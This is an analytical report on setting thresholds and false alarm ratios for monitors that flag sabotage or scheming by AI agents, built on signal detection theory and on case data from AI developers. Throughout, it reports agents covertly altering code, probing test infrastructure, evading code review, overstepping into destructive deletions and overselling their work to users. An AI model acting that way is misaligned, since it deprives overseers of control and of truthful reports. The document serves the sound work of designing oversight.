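# Who should set the false alarm ratio for monitors that flag scheming AI

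## How a monitor flags an AI agent, and what the false alarm ratio is

An AI agent is a program built on a large language model that works through a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files, querying databases and sending data to other systems. It uses the result of each action to choose the next. Claude Code and Codex, from the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, are agents that write and run software for users. Model developers also use agents internally to work on safety research and on training later models, according to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI.

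An agent with that much access can commit sabotage, which is a harmful act against the task, the user or the developer. In simulations that Lynch, Hughes and colleagues ran, models acting as agents covertly changed code, and mislabelled transcripts (the records of a session) in ways that would shape later outcomes. Scheming means that an AI system covertly pursues ends its developers or users did not intend, while appearing to cooperate. It is one possible explanation for sabotage, but an agent can also wreck a database by mistake.

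Researchers disagree about whether current systems scheme. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compared research on the question with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, and found that both relied on anecdote and had too few control conditions. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, and asked for better experiments because they take the risk seriously.

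Developers have not waited for an answer, and there seems little reason to, since the behaviour can do damage whatever explains it. During a cybersecurity test that was impossible to pass because of a misconfiguration, UK AISI saw a model run code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own test infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage. OpenAI paused internal use of a model while it built new safeguards, after monitoring found behaviour that earlier tests had missed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praised the company for the pause and for disclosing it, but did not accept monitoring as a medium or long-term answer to models that keep trying to get round their restrictions. Even if he is right, somebody has to decide how sensitive the monitors should be for now.

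### From an action to a response

A monitor is an automated system, usually another AI model, that scores an agent's activity for signs of sabotage. The monitor raises a flag when the score passes a set level, called the threshold.

In one incident Anthropic logged, a programmer asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those whose names fit a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how such a command is now checked before it runs. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, skip the monitor, as do edits inside the project's own folder. A deletion on a shared server goes to the monitor, which has two stages. The first is fast and returns only a yes or no, with instructions to err on the side of blocking.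 If it flags the action, a slower second stage reasons about the same material before deciding. The second stage removes most of the first stage's false alarms, but it also lets through a few dangerous actions that the first stage flagged.

If both stages flag the deletion, the system blocks it and tells the agent why, and the agent usually finds another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, control goes back to a person. Anthropic made this the default for subscribers on several plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Within the company, the same monitor had stopped an agent from killing processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of running software) and from deletions that would have brought down training jobs on hundreds of chips.

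Many monitors give a number, say from 0 to 100, which makes the threshold easy to identify. Claude Code's first stage gives no number, so the wording of its instruction sets the threshold instead. Instructing it to "err on the side of blocking" amounts to setting a low threshold.

Other monitors look at activity only after it has happened. In the offline monitoring that GovAI describes, a model reads transcripts of finished work, and human reviewers examine what it flags, decide whether it is concerning and choose a response. The number of cases that reach a person can be small. A commentary on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) puts it at about 50 agent runs a week, after a second-stage filter removes false alarms.

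OpenAI's system falls between the two. According to *Misalignment monitoring*, the monitor runs alongside the agent with some delay, and can send the customer an alert or stop the conversation. By then the agent may already have acted, and stopping the conversation does not undo the action.

OpenAI tells its customers that a flag means the agent's actions need review, and that it does not establish that the agent went against its instructions. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* asks users to compare the findings with what they had wanted done and, where the product allows it, to continue the conversation if nothing is wrong. In some cases, such as on a phone, the chat may end for good without a detailed explanation. The response to a flag matters a great deal for the threshold because it determines how much harm a false alarm does. A log entry that nobody reads does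 almost none. Anthropic says that a false alarm in Claude Code results in one retry, whereas a conversation that cannot resume may leave the user's job unfinished.

### Four outcomes and two kinds of error

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 agent sessions, ten contain sabotage, and a monitor flags every session that scores above 70. With invented but not absurd figures, the sessions might divide as follows.

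| | Sabotage | Harmless activity |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 8 (caught) | 200 (false alarms) |
| **Not flagged** | 2 (missed) | 9,790 (rightly left alone) |

This table gives four quantities that people often confuse. The *false alarm rate*, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless activity that the monitor flags, here 200 out of 9,990, or about 2%. The *miss rate*, or false negative rate, is the share of sabotage that the monitor misses, here 2 out of 10, or 20%. The *base rate* is the share of all activity that is sabotage, here 0.1%. *Precision* is the share of flagged activity that is sabotage, here 8 out of 208, or just under 4%.

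Although this monitor's false alarm rate is only 2%, a reviewer who opens one of its flags will find nothing wrong about 96 times in 100. Harmless sessions outnumber sabotage by 999 to 1, so even 2% of them far outnumber the sabotage sessions. If only one session in the 10,000 were sabotage, the same monitor at the same threshold would have a precision of about 0.4%.

Anthropic's search for incidents that arose because test runs turned out to have internet access gives an idea of the real proportions. A first scan of roughly 481 million transcripts, for signs such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million, a little under 2%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts, and the search again found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about. The first scan looked for internet access, not sabotage, so these figures aren't a fair measure of its precision. But they show why a search for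 rare events starts with an over-sensitive filter that takes little compute, followed by a careful one.

The bottom row of the table is harder to fill in than the top because reviewers see what the monitor flags, while a missed act of sabotage looks to everyone like an ordinary session. Estimating a miss rate therefore requires a set of known cases. UK AISI tested its monitor for cheating against examples that people had found by hand, and still treated the resulting counts as a lower bound. Developers also write synthetic attacks, which are made-up transcripts containing the kind of harm they fear, and check how many the monitor flags.

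Now move the threshold. The same monitor and the same 10,000 sessions might give these results:

| Threshold | Sabotage caught | Sabotage missed | False alarms | Precision | False alarms per missed act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 20% | 4 |
| 70 | 8 | 2 | 200 | 3.8% | 100 |
| 50 | 9 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 1,000 |

Some harmless sessions look suspicious and some sabotage looks routine, so the scores of the two groups overlap. Lowering the threshold flags more of both, so this monitor can't catch more sabotage without raising more false alarms. Each further reduction adds more false alarms for every extra case of sabotage caught, because the sabotage still uncaught is the kind that most resembles ordinary work.

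A better monitor reduces the overlap between the two sets of scores. It might catch nine of the ten acts with only 15 false alarms, which means fewer missed acts and fewer false alarms than at the settings of 90 and 70. Better monitors are worth having, but as long as any overlap remains, someone still has to decide where in it to set the threshold.

### The value ratio, the threshold and the outcome ratio

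The phrase "false alarm ratio" could refer to three things. The *value ratio* is the number of false alarms worth accepting to catch one more act of sabotage, a value judgement that someone could make without ever having seen a monitor. The *threshold* is a setting on a particular monitor. The *outcome ratio* is the number of false alarms per missed act that a system actually produces, as in the last column above. The question in this report is who should set the value ratio.

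The three stop matching when circumstances change. Suppose sabotage becomes ten times rarer, occurring in one session in 10,000, while the threshold stays at 70 and nobody changes their mind about anything. The monitor still raises about 200 false alarms but now misses 0.2 acts on average, so the outcome ratio rises from 100 to 1,000.

Even with a fixed value ratio, the best threshold depends on the base rate of sabotage. Suppose a person would accept up to 100 false alarms to catch one more act of sabotage. If 10,000 sessions include ten such acts, lowering the threshold from 90 to 70 catches three more of them and adds 180 false alarms. That is 60 false alarms per additional catch, so the person should lower the threshold. If the sessions include only one act, the same change adds an average of 600 false alarms per additional catch, and the person should leave the threshold at 90. The best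 threshold can be calculated from the value ratio, the base rate and the monitor's error rates.

The value ratio can also be worked out from the threshold a team chooses. A team that settles on 70 after seeing the table has accepted 60 false alarms for each of the last three catches. It has also declined to go down to 50, where one more catch would have meant 800 more false alarms. Its choice therefore implies a value ratio somewhere between 60 and 800, even if nobody named a figure. A team without such a table may have copied a default, or picked the number of flags its reviewers could get through in a week. The implied ratio is then nobody's considered opinion, but it still determines what the monitor lets through. This seems to me the best reason for asking who sets the ratio, since it will otherwise be set by accident.

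An error rate alone is also not enough to judge whether a threshold is right. Anthropic reported that its full two-stage monitor missed 17% of a small set of real actions in which an agent had overstepped. The company wrote that whether this is acceptable depends on how the user had been supervising the agent. The monitor is a large improvement for someone who had been running the agent with no checks, and arguably a step back for someone who had been reading every request carefully.

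### What counts as a true flag

Even when reviewers look closely, they often cannot tell sabotage from harmless activity, and this is hardest when they suspect scheming. The tables so far are based on the assumption that they can.

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. It may be overeager, and go further in helping than the user would approve. It may make an honest mistake about what the action will affect. An outsider may have planted instructions in something the agent processed, which is called prompt injection. Or the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own, which Anthropic had not seen in practice when it described the system. The same commands that deleted the branches could have had more than one of these causes. The cause hardly matters for blocking, since Anthropic's monitor is meant to block in all four cases, but it matters a good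 deal when counting false alarms.

Definitions of sabotage vary. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on the model Claude Opus 4.6 applies the word to an AI that uses its access to tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of later catastrophe. The definition includes inadvertent acts, and the report's account of the threat extends to innocent mistakes when the stakes are high. This is broader than everyday usage, in which sabotage is normally deliberate, but it is also narrower because it excludes damage unrelated to catastrophe, such as most damage to databases.

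A definition based on intent also has problems. Summerfield and colleagues discuss a study of models playing chess against a strong program. The researchers counted some unexpected moves as attempted hacks because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent, but it might also have been playing badly. Summerfield and colleagues did accept that a model was attempting a hack when it tried to rewrite the position on the board.

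The clearest example of how much depends on a rubric's wording is *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which applied written rubrics to 8,600 real sessions, with an AI model as judge. One rubric covers overselling, where an agent gives the user a better picture of its work than the evidence supports. To count as severe, a case must have serious consequences or be flagrant. Honest incompetence does not count as severe, but proof of intent isn't required if the agent had no basis at all for what it reported. In one session rated severe, a faulty tool returned sixteen empty answers to questions meant for the user, and the agent wrote up a dozen decisions that the user had never made. In another, the agent listed a link under "Verified working" though it had no way to view the page the link was on. That counts as overselling but not as severe, and it is labelled a "tough call",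 which means that repeated judging would split about evenly.

Under these rules, 1.8% of the sessions in one public dataset contained severe overselling. The rules look sensible to me, but a drafter who required proof of intent would have reported a lower figure from the same transcripts.

The definition of sabotage can greatly affect how well a monitor appears to perform. Suppose that 30 of the 200 false alarms in the first table were overeager acts that did real damage, with no sign of a hidden aim. If the definition includes them, precision rises from under 4% to about 18%, even though the monitor has not changed. A broad definition suits a monitor that merely blocks an action and lets the agent try again. It is much less suitable for accusing a model of scheming, which might lead the developer to withdraw the model from use. Two companies could declare that they will accept 100 false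 alarms to catch one more act of sabotage and still run quite different monitors, because one counts a careless deletion as a catch and the other as a false alarm.

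## How the ratio follows from the stakes

Once a team has agreed on what counts as sabotage, it can get from the value ratio to the threshold with a little arithmetic. Write R for the value ratio, so that catching one more act of sabotage is worth R false alarms, and let one false alarm cost one unit. A monitor examines a session, and on everything the monitor has seen, the probability of sabotage is p. A flag then has a chance p of gaining R units and a chance 1 − p of losing one. Flagging pays on average when

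p × R > 1 − p

which rearranges to

p > 1 / (1 + R).

Under the expected-cost rule, if missing a sabotage attempt is R times as bad as raising a false alarm, an R of 9 means the team should flag any session with more than a 10% chance of being sabotage. The cut-off falls to about 1% if R is 100, and to about 0.01% if R is 10,000. At cut-offs this low, nearly every flag will be a false alarm, which is tolerable as long as a flag only leads to someone reviewing the session.

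Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, derives the same rule for regulators. They should prohibit something when the probability that it is harmful, multiplied by the gain from stopping it, exceeds the probability that it is benign, multiplied by the loss from stopping it. R is that gain divided by that loss. Kaplow also gives the example of a patient whose odds of being ill are 1 to 4 and whose test result is uninformative. If treating a sick patient does a hundred times as much good as treating a healthy one does harm, the doctor should still treat. By the same reasoning, a small probability of disaster may justify refusing a nuclear power plant a licence.

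A team that tunes its monitor for accuracy has chosen an R of 1, probably without noticing, because accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If one session in 10,000 is sabotage, a monitor that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate, and few working monitors could beat that. Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, argue that nobody should call a decision rule optimal without saying what it is optimal for. R can also be lower than 1, as in Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, though the maxim is about punishing someone, whereas a flag leads to a second look.

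### The same rule as a test of evidence

The probability p mixes two things: how common sabotage is, and how suspicious this particular session looks. The likelihood ratio measures only the suspicion. A likelihood ratio of 20 means that sabotage produces a score like this one 20 times as often as harmless work does. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of sabotage after seeing the score are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If b is the base rate, the expected-cost rule becomes: flag when

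likelihood ratio > ((1 − b) / b) / R.

If one session in 10,000 is sabotage, the odds against it are 9,999 to 1. A session is then worth flagging when its likelihood ratio is above about 100 if R is 100, or about 10 if R is 1,000. If sabotage becomes ten times rarer, both thresholds rise tenfold.

The formula predates AI monitoring by several decades. It comes from signal detection theory, which engineers developed to pick out electronic signals, such as radar echoes, from noise. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, credit it to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox in 1954. David Green and John Swets made the theory standard in psychology with a 1966 textbook, and Swets (1992), in *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, discussed cases where someone has to make a yes-or-no decision from evidence that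 is a matter of degree. The cost term in the original formula combines four payoffs. It is the benefit of rightly leaving something alone plus the cost of a false alarm, divided by the benefit of a catch plus the cost of a miss. R is the reciprocal of that fraction.

HIV testing shows what can happen when a threshold isn't recalculated for a new use. According to Swets and colleagues, manufacturers chose the thresholds for the blood tests when laboratories were using them to screen donations, and didn't change them when clinics began using the tests to diagnose people, although alarming a healthy person does much more harm than throwing away a good pint of blood. The tests also moved between populations with infection rates ranging from about 30 to 45,000 per 100,000. Even if the harm from each kind of error stayed the same, that range would move the best cut-off, expressed as a likelihood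 ratio, from about 3,000 to nearly 1. A developer that uses a single threshold for customers' routine coding and for untested models doing internal research may be making the same mistake, since there is little reason to expect sabotage to be equally common in both.

### Two settings of one monitor

Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent sessions a day, and 10 of them contain sabotage. Its monitor has two settings. Setting A flags 1% of harmless sessions and catches 9 of the 10 sessions with sabotage. Setting B flags 0.1% of harmless sessions and catches 7.

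A therefore produces about 1,000 false alarms a day and B about 100. Moving from B to A adds 900 false alarms and two catches, or 450 false alarms for each extra catch. If a review costs $50, each extra catch costs $22,500, so A is worth using only if each one prevents more than that much harm.

If an act of sabotage does $10,000 of harm, R is 10,000 divided by 50, or 200, and the company should choose B. It would spend about $5,000 a day on false alarms and avert $70,000 of harm. With A it would avert $90,000 but spend $50,000, which leaves it about $25,000 a day worse off than with B. If an act does $1 million of harm, R is 20,000 and the company should choose A, because the two extra catches avert $2 million of harm a day for $45,000 of extra review.

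Setting A should be judged by the cost of the two catches it adds over setting B, rather than by its average cost per catch. A produces about 111 false alarms per catch, or roughly $5,600 of review, which is less than the $10,000 harm a catch prevents. But B makes seven of A's nine catches with a tenth of the false alarms, so the last two cost far more than the average.

The evidence test gives the same answers. The sessions that A flags and B does not include 20% of all sabotage and 0.9% of all harmless work, so their likelihood ratio is about 22. With a harm of $10,000, flagging requires a likelihood ratio of about 50, which these sessions don't reach. With a harm of $1 million, it requires only 0.5, which they exceed. At those stakes, the company should review a session even if its score is slightly more typical of harmless work than of sabotage.

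A real monitor may not have the setting that the formula gives. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that scores take a limited number of values. If some share of harmless sessions gets the highest possible score, no threshold that flags anything can have a false alarm rate below that share. A team therefore often chooses between a few settings, much as in this example.

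### Why R should differ between kinds of action

So far we have assumed that catching sabotage prevents all of its harm. That is true only if the review happens in time, the reviewer recognises the sabotage, and somebody can still stop it. A better estimate of a catch's value multiplies the harm by the share that review can still prevent and by the chance that the reviewer recognises the sabotage. Dividing that value by the cost of a false alarm gives R. The figures below are invented and again assume that a false alarm costs $50.

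| Action and timing of review | Harm if nobody steps in | Share review can prevent | Chance reviewer recognises it | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending customer records outside the company; review comes first | $1,000,000 | 100% | 90% | 18,000 |
| The same leak; review comes the next day | $1,000,000 | 2% | 90% | 360 |
| A subtle change to a research result; review comes before anyone relies on it | $1,000,000 | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |
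| Deleting files that a backup still holds; review comes the next day | $2,000 | 50% | 90% | 18 |

The leak does the same damage in both of its rows, but R is fifty times lower when the review comes a day late, because by then the records have already been sent. Given the monitor and base rate in the worked example, the company should use setting A if it can hold the transfer until someone has checked it, and setting B if it can't. For the deleted files, R is low because the harm is small and easy to undo.

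In medicine, too, the threshold for using a remedy depends on how well the remedy works. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a drug that prevents a tenth of heart attacks but gives 1% of patients a serious side effect. If the two harms are equally bad, only patients with at least a 10% risk of a heart attack should take it. If the drug prevented a fifth of heart attacks, the cut-off would be 5%. A late review is a weak remedy, so it needs stronger evidence to justify it than a prompt review does.

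Reviewers who overlook true flags also weaken the case for setting A. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports that auditors given 90 minutes per research project flagged 51% of the sabotaged projects and 31% of the honest ones at one cut-off. If the company's reviewers recognised only 51% of the sabotage they reviewed, the harm needed to justify setting A would rise from $22,500 to about $44,000. If they also mistook 31% of honest sessions for sabotage, a false alarm would cost more than $50, since some of those sessions would lead to an investigation or a halted project.

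The response to an alarm can matter more than the monitor's accuracy. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, studied monitors that predict when an agent is going to fail at a task, so that the system can abandon the attempt and start again. They calculated that a monitor with a fixed accuracy of 90% could lower the success rate by five percentage points or raise it by 35, depending entirely on how likely the new attempt was to succeed. Although they studied failure rather than sabotage, a sabotage monitor's effect also depends on what people do with its flags.

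A response that prevents more harm often costs more when the alarm is false. For example, holding a transfer for review keeps the customer waiting. If the wait costs $200 on top of the $50 review, R for the leak drops from 18,000 to 3,600. The cost of review also varies between flags. One might need a glance at a log, while another needs a week of rerunning experiments. Kaplow notes that when investigation costs differ, it can be right to drop a case with strong evidence and pursue one with weaker evidence, which a team can't do if it works through its flags strictly in order of score.

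Late reviews can still prevent further sabotage, which pushes R back up. An agent's sabotage may come from a fault in the model, and thousands of copies of that model may be running. Catching one act a day late doesn't undo it, but it may lead the developer to fix or withdraw the model before other copies do the same. This is the best reason for reviewing finished transcripts, a practice GovAI describes. The value of what a developer learns is hard to put in dollars, but it is probably largest the first time a new kind of sabotage appears and much smaller by the fiftieth.

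All this counts against a single company-wide R. Kaplow similarly criticizes legal standards that require the same probability in every case, because gains and losses can differ by orders of magnitude between cases and no fixed multiplier suits them all. *ScopeJudge* (2026) takes a step away from a single ratio for monitors of AI agents that probe computer systems for weaknesses. If the monitor misses a violation, the agent has already acted outside its permitted scope. A false alarm only sends a legitimate action to a human reviewer, though many false alarms can tire the reviewer. *ScopeJudge* recommends two operating points, one that catches most violations with few false alarms and another that catches as many as possible before precision drops sharply.

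### When people disagree about R

Someone who runs a product and someone who worries about catastrophe will disagree about how much catching a scheming AI is worth. Doctors have long faced the same problem with medical tests, and *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) introduced a method that doesn't require them to agree first. The method calculates how much good each test does at every plausible value of R, and identifies the values at which the choice of test changes.

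The measure of good is net benefit, which equals true catches − (false alarms / R). Medical papers usually divide this by the number of patients. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) works through a hypothetical case of 100 men with raised levels of a protein linked to prostate cancer, 25 of whom have an aggressive tumour. A new blood marker would send 72 of the men for a biopsy, including 22 of the 25 with an aggressive tumour. The choice is between using the marker and giving all 100 men a biopsy.

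A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one aggressive cancer accepts nine unnecessary biopsies per catch, so R is 9. Doing a biopsy on everyone then scores 25 − 75/9, or 16.7, and using the marker scores slightly less, at 22 − 50/9, or 16.4. For a doctor who would do 20 biopsies, R is 19 and the gap is wider. At an R of 4, the marker scores higher, by 9.5 to 6.25. The marker helps only doctors and patients who are fairly reluctant to do biopsies.

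The table below shows the same calculation for the company's monitor, in catches per day. It includes flagging everything and flagging nothing because either could be the best policy.

| R | Flag nothing | Setting B | Setting A | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | **0** | −3 | −91 | −9,989 |
| 100 | 0 | **6.0** | −1.0 | −990 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 6.9 | **8.0** | −90 |
| 20,000 | 0 | 7.0 | **8.95** | 5.0 |
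| 200,000 | 0 | 7.0 | 9.0 | **9.5** |

Below an R of about 14, the monitor is not worth running. Setting B is best from about 14 to 450, and setting A from 450 to about 99,000. Above that, the company should review every session. People need to settle a disagreement about R only when their estimates fall in different ranges. A manager who puts R at 1,000 and a safety researcher who puts it at 50,000 should both choose A, but two colleagues who say 300 and 600 have to settle their difference because 300 favors B and 600 favors A.

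The method also shows who would gain from a new monitor. Suppose a supplier offers one that catches eight acts a day with 300 false alarms. It beats both existing settings for anyone whose R lies between 200 and 700, but offers no gain over the rest of the range, which is most of it. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) compares decision curves, which plot the benefit across different cost ratios, with a rival method, cost curves, which plot the loss from errors.

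Someone still has to decide which values of R are plausible. Vickers and colleagues do this by asking about cases with obvious answers. Their imagined urologist would not biopsy a man whose risk of cancer is below 5%, partly because the biopsy causes an infection in about 4% of men, and cannot picture many patients refusing one at a risk above 20%. That puts R between 4 and 19. A company could likewise ask its staff whether they would open 20 harmless sessions to stop a million-dollar leak, and then whether they would open ten million. A team that can't rule out any value of R isn't ready to choose a monitor. Vickers and colleagues similarly argue that a predicted cancer risk of 40% can't help anyone decide if nobody knows whether it is high or low.

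### If the harm has no limit

The objection to the expected-cost rule is that it breaks down for the outcome that worries many safety researchers most, an irreversible catastrophe. If the harm is infinite, then R is infinite too, the cut-off probability is zero, and the rule requires flagging every session whatever the evidence.

A single act of sabotage will rarely decide whether a catastrophe happens, so the value of catching one is less than the harm of the catastrophe. Suppose the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion and one act raises its probability by one in ten million. Catching that act is then worth $10 million. At $50 a review, this gives an R of 200,000, and in the last row of the table the best policy is already to flag everything. Using finite numbers makes the objection less absurd but doesn't remove it.

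Aircraft inspectors also have a reason to flag anything doubtful, since a missed crack in a wing can kill passengers, while grounding a sound plane costs money. But Swets and colleagues point out that cracks are so rare that even fairly strict thresholds tend to produce an unworkable number of false alarms. They also cite a detector for plastic explosives that would catch 95% of bombs and flag 5% of innocent luggage. In normal use, it would raise an estimated five million false alarms for each real bomb. If losing an airliner costs $2 billion, searching the flagged luggage is worthwhile as long as each search costs less than $400. This calculation assumes that staff still search properly after several million harmless suitcases, which is hard to believe.

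A better answer is that review capacity is limited. Suppose the company's reviewers can examine 1,000 sessions a day. At setting A the monitor flags about 1,009, and the reviewers catch about nine acts of sabotage. If the monitor flags all 100,000, they can examine only one in a hundred, chosen at random, and will catch one act every ten days on average. Flagging everything therefore catches less sabotage, however terrible the sabotage is. The harm from a false alarm is now the chance that a reviewer misses real sabotage elsewhere, rather than $50, so a worse catastrophe raises both the harm from a false alarm and the harm from a miss. If the reviewers instead start with the highest scores and work down, the score they reach by the end of the day acts as a threshold.

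This answers only part of the objection. It explains how to use 1,000 reviews but not why there should be 1,000, and unlimited harm would seem to justify hiring reviewers without end. It also does not apply to a monitor that blocks actions automatically, since blocking needs no reviewer. A monitor that blocks everything amounts to not using the agent, which may sometimes be the right choice. If a company believes that an action could do unlimited harm, and no monitor or reviewer can rule that harm out, changing the threshold will not solve the problem. The sensible course is to deny the agent that kind of access, as a regulator might refuse the nuclear licence.

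Duffey (2026), in *Admissibility Alignment*, suggests a way to keep extreme harms from dominating the calculation. An institution first rules out any policy whose probability of an unacceptable outcome is above a set limit, or whose average loss in the worst few per cent of cases is too high. It then chooses among the rest by expected value. A company could use this method to decide which actions an agent may take, then use R for those that remain. Somebody still has to choose the limits, and Duffey accepts that trading false alarms against catastrophic risk is a value judgement. The method makes that judgement more visible, which is some improvement.

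### If nobody knows the probabilities

The other, more practical objection is that the formula needs the base rate of sabotage and the share of it that each setting catches, and nobody has good figures for either. A monitor's score doesn't supply the missing probability, because a score of 70 need not mean a 70% chance of sabotage. Vickers and colleagues illustrate the danger with a cancer model whose predictions are all ten times too low. The model still ranks patients correctly, but a man with a 40% risk is told it is 4% and declines a biopsy he needs.

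A deployer can run a monitor on ordinary traffic known to be harmless and set the threshold so that the monitor flags, say, 1% of it. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* recommends this for monitors that look for misuse, because it fixes the false alarm rate however common misuse is. The company then knows what it will spend on false alarms. The number of real cases it will catch for that money still depends on the base rate, which can't be estimated from test sets because they contain far more misuse than real traffic does.

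The company can learn more from a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation with different assumptions. Here are the two settings again, with different guesses about how common sabotage is.

| Acts of sabotage per 100,000 sessions | False alarms per extra catch at setting A | Harm per act above which A is worth it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45 | $2,250 |
| 10 | 450 | $22,500 |
| 1 | 4,500 | $225,000 |
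| 0.1 | 45,000 | $2.25 million |

For a harm of $1 million, A is the right choice in the first three rows. The company only needs to know whether the base rate is above about one session in 440,000, and people may be able to agree on that even when they can't agree on a number. For a harm of $100,000, the right choice changes between the second and third rows. Someone who thinks that current models scheme and someone who thinks the evidence is mostly anecdote could easily place the base rate on opposite sides of that threshold, and repeating the calculation will not settle their disagreement.

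Collecting more data may not settle it either. Jain and Vedam audited records of coding agents to see whether, at a given point, it was better to restart an attempt or let it run. None of their 103 comparisons produced strong enough evidence to meet their standard for recommending either option. They could easily establish success, because a program could test whether the code worked. Sabotage is much rarer than a failed coding task, and the agent may be trying to hide it. If the agent also adjusts its behaviour to the threshold, the base rate will change while people are measuring it.

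The figures for how much sabotage each setting catches are no more reliable, because they usually come from synthetic attacks and real sabotage may look different. Setting A might catch nine out of ten synthetic attacks but only seven out of ten real ones, the same as B. A would then produce 900 more false alarms a day without catching any more real sabotage, and no value of R would justify them.

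## How well current monitors separate sabotage from ordinary work

Computer security faced the same shortage of figures long before anyone monitored AI agents. An intrusion detection system scans network logs and raises an alarm when something looks like a break-in. Break-ins are rare among the events a network records. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) calculates how low the false alarm rate must be for the alarms to be very useful.

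Axelsson's example is a small office with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write about a million log records a day. There are two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in about ten records. Axelsson therefore treats the day as 100,000 events of ten records each, two of which are intrusions. One security officer, who probably has other duties, deals with the alarms. If the detector catches 70% of intrusions, the alarms the officer gets each day depend on the false alarm rate as follows.

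| False alarm rate | False alarms a day | Intrusions caught a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 1.4 | 58% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 1.4 | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 1.4 | 1.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 1.4 | 0.14% |

Axelsson concluded that the office needs a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000. At that rate, catching every intrusion would raise precision only from 58% to 66%, whereas a tenfold increase in the false alarm rate would cut precision to 12%. Axelsson did not expect the problem to ease with time, because faster computers produce more log records without attracting proportionally more intruders. The same could easily happen with AI agents if companies run many more of them on harmless work.

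Several of the detectors that Axelsson reviewed had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, so only between one in ten and one in a thousand of their alarms would have been real. Detectors that looked for known patterns of attack came closer to the target than those that looked for anything unusual. But in trials for DARPA, the US military's research agency, detection rates fell sharply when the attacks were new to the detectors. False alarm rates didn't rise, but Axelsson suspected this was only because the testers had varied the attacks and not the ordinary traffic. A monitor for AI agents could likewise raise more false alarms than expected if its developer measures the rate on one company's work and then sells the monitor to another company.

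The figure of 1 in 100,000 does not carry over directly to AI monitors, because it comes from Axelsson's judgement that people stop taking alarms seriously when half of them are false, not from a comparison of costs. Under the expected-cost rule, requiring half of all flags to be real implies an R of about 1. A company with an R of 1,000 would still gain from running the detector in the bottom row of the table, provided its reviewers kept reading the flags. The dependence on base rates does carry over, so nobody can predict an AI monitor's precision without knowing the base rate.

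### How often agents misbehave in ordinary use

For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research organisation Transluce surveyed 8,600 coding sessions to measure how often misalignment occurs outside artificial tests. It looked for overselling and for what it called monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens the monitoring or review of its own work without the user's permission. Severe cases were again those that were flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going straight into a live product.

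Some of the sessions came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and the rest from Transluce's own staff.

| | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Severe monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Severe overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

That is roughly 95 sessions with severe evasion in the public data and at most one in Transluce's. Part of the gap may come from differences between users. One person's sessions accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases, possibly because that person had written explicit rules for code review, which gave the agents more to break. Leaving that user out would bring the public figure down to about 1%. Many other sessions involved no review, so the agent had nothing to evade. The two groups may also have used different models for different kinds of work, and Transluce warns against comparing models on this data for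 that reason.

The survey also has a base-rate problem. An AI judge decided which sessions were severe, and a judge that wrongly marked just 1% of harmless sessions as severe would produce about 50 false cases in 5,000, more than half of the total that Transluce reported. For every case marked severe, Transluce had another model write the best argument that the agent had done nothing wrong, and then decide whether to overturn the verdict. The staff read the disagreements and revised the rubric. This should have removed many false cases, though it can't recover severe cases that the judge missed. Transluce found that judges had much more trouble noticing an agent's omissions than its actions, and it called a case severe only when the transcript alone could prove it.

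None of this gives a base rate for scheming. Agents in the severe evasion cases were often overeager. They reasoned that a change was minor and that skipping a check was pragmatic, and sometimes the user appeared to go along with it. An agent can commit severe evasion without any hidden aim, so the 1.9% may include no scheming. It may also miss some, because an agent that successfully concealed its aims would produce a transcript that looked ordinary.

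OpenAI has far more data. In March 2026 it reported that it had monitored tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's work on a task) from coding agents inside the company. About 1,000 set off moderate-severity alerts, and none set off an alert of the highest severity. If the total was between ten and fifty million, the rate of moderate alerts was between one in 10,000 and one in 50,000 trajectories. Even the higher rate is almost 200 times lower than the rate of severe evasion in SWE-chat.

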